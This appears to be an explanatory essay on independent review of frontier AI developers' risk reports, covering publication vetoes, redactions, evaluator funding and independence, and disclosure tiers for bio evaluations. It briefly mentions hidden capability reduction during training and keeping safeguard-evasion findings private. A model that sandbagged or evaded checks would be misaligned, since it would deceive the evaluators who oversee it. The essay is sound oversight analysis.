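MCNAIR's agreement is weaker evidence than METR's, because a reviewer with only public documents could not have noticed an omission like the missing survey answer. At a minimum, MCNAIR wants an assessor to see all the private data behind a determination, be able to ask follow-up questions, and publish a conclusion. It cites SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of how this could work.

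### Who controls what reviewers publish

A reviewer with private access has to agree to some limits on publication, and these affect how much readers can rely on its verdict. For its two 2026 reviews, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and its checks led to only one change, in March, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model.

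A developer's veto over publication is a problem even if it is never used, because readers see only the reviews that the developer let through. Anthropic reduced this problem by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said at the time that it wanted to move to letting developers redact reviews but not block them.

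Anthropic's newer arrangement does this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and likened them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models.

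Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers access, conflicts of interest, independence, methods and sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write it, has published how it applies each part.

| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic, March and May 2026 | Private materials and answers to questions | Could redact or veto |
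| METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each organization | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| SecureBio's practice under AEF-1 | Asks for near-final models, and for versions without safeguards | Can have confidential business information removed, but can't hide poor results |

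A delay that pushes a finding past the release date can do as much damage as a redaction, so an assessor should say when it finished its report and how long the developer asked it to wait. SecureBio's rules help with redactions because it states whether anything it removed materially affects its conclusions. It also says in its public report if it had too little access to assess the model properly.

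Anthropic's scaling policy bars reviewing organizations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors from having a financial stake in the company. The reviewers and their superiors can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. The policy also warns against teams whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Such dependence is harder to avoid than owning shares. An evaluator that needs early access to do its job has a reason to avoid a harsh review, even if it never takes any money.

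SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses this, and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum. This would weaken the link between a company's payment and the verdict on that company. But the money would still come from the industry, and the Forum is an industry body, so someone else would have to choose the assessors.

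None of this guarantees that a review takes place. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions keep outsiders from judging the conclusions. Otherwise the company is "working toward" regular reviews, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one. A model that crossed CB-2 but not the research threshold would not trigger the requirement, no matter how much of the weapons chapter Anthropic redacted.

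### What can stay secret

According to AISI's summary, the Canadian post on what evaluators should share argues for maximum transparency, except for datasets on weapons and hacking and for what testers learn about getting past safeguards.

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three levels of disclosure.

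| Tier | Who sees it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, models tested, participants, sample tasks, main results, general level of risk, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, how evaluators enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

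These are general guidelines, and an item's tier can change with the result. Most of the sorting is sensible, but Tier 2 includes both the full threat models and the detailed interpretation, where a developer would explain which attackers it has in mind and why the score matters. The public, with only Tier 1, can see that a model scored 61% and that the risk is "medium", but not most of the reasoning that connects the two.

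Developers could publish more of the connecting assumptions without much danger. For example, stating "We assume that novices get stuck at laboratory work and not at planning" wouldn't help an attacker. The case for publishing elicitation details is less clear. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted them to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours evaluators spent or the general kind of tools they used.

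According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a capability. There is less to hide if the claim is right, and outsiders need the details to look for mistakes. Anthropic's CB-2 determination for Mythos 5.1 is a claim of this kind, which strengthens MCNAIR's case for outside access. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum says researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. The public would then get a risk judgment with almost no capability finding, when people would most want to know what the model did.

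### Statements in place of the missing detail

When a developer withholds something, an outsider who has seen it can tell readers whether it matters. METR did this in March for five passages that Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic had labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property, and METR found that label appropriate, although one of the four was commercially sensitive without containing any intellectual property. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. In October 2025, METR had also confirmed that Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred.

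Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR says at the top of the report that, except where it notes otherwise, it had no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions.

This is useful, but it tells readers only that the missing details didn't matter to METR's conclusions. A reader who starts from different assumptions might have found them decisive. A statement about a measurement avoids much of this difficulty because it can report what the reviewer did. For a test with secret questions, it might read (with invented numbers):

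> We read all the questions and regraded 60 answers chosen at random. We agreed with the published grade on 57. The developer removed one passage, which named a pathogen, from our review. We have no financial interest in the developer.

If an expert regraded 60 answers and agreed with the original grades on 57, the agreement rate would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 98%. The check would take the expert perhaps a few days, and readers would learn how reliable the grading was without seeing the questions.

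### What reviewers still can't check

METR acknowledged that its pilot review relied on the assumption that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. It had asked the company to complete a checklist of assumptions, such as that no training had silently reduced a relevant ability. It then wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but managed only one before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the difference in effective compute between models.

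Resident reviewers should do better on this kind of problem, because they can talk to more people and look things up. They will still have trouble with facts the developer doesn't know. METR did not review the weapons chapters of the February 2026 risk report. If it had, it might well have shared Anthropic's false assumption that the biological filters covered everyone they needed to.
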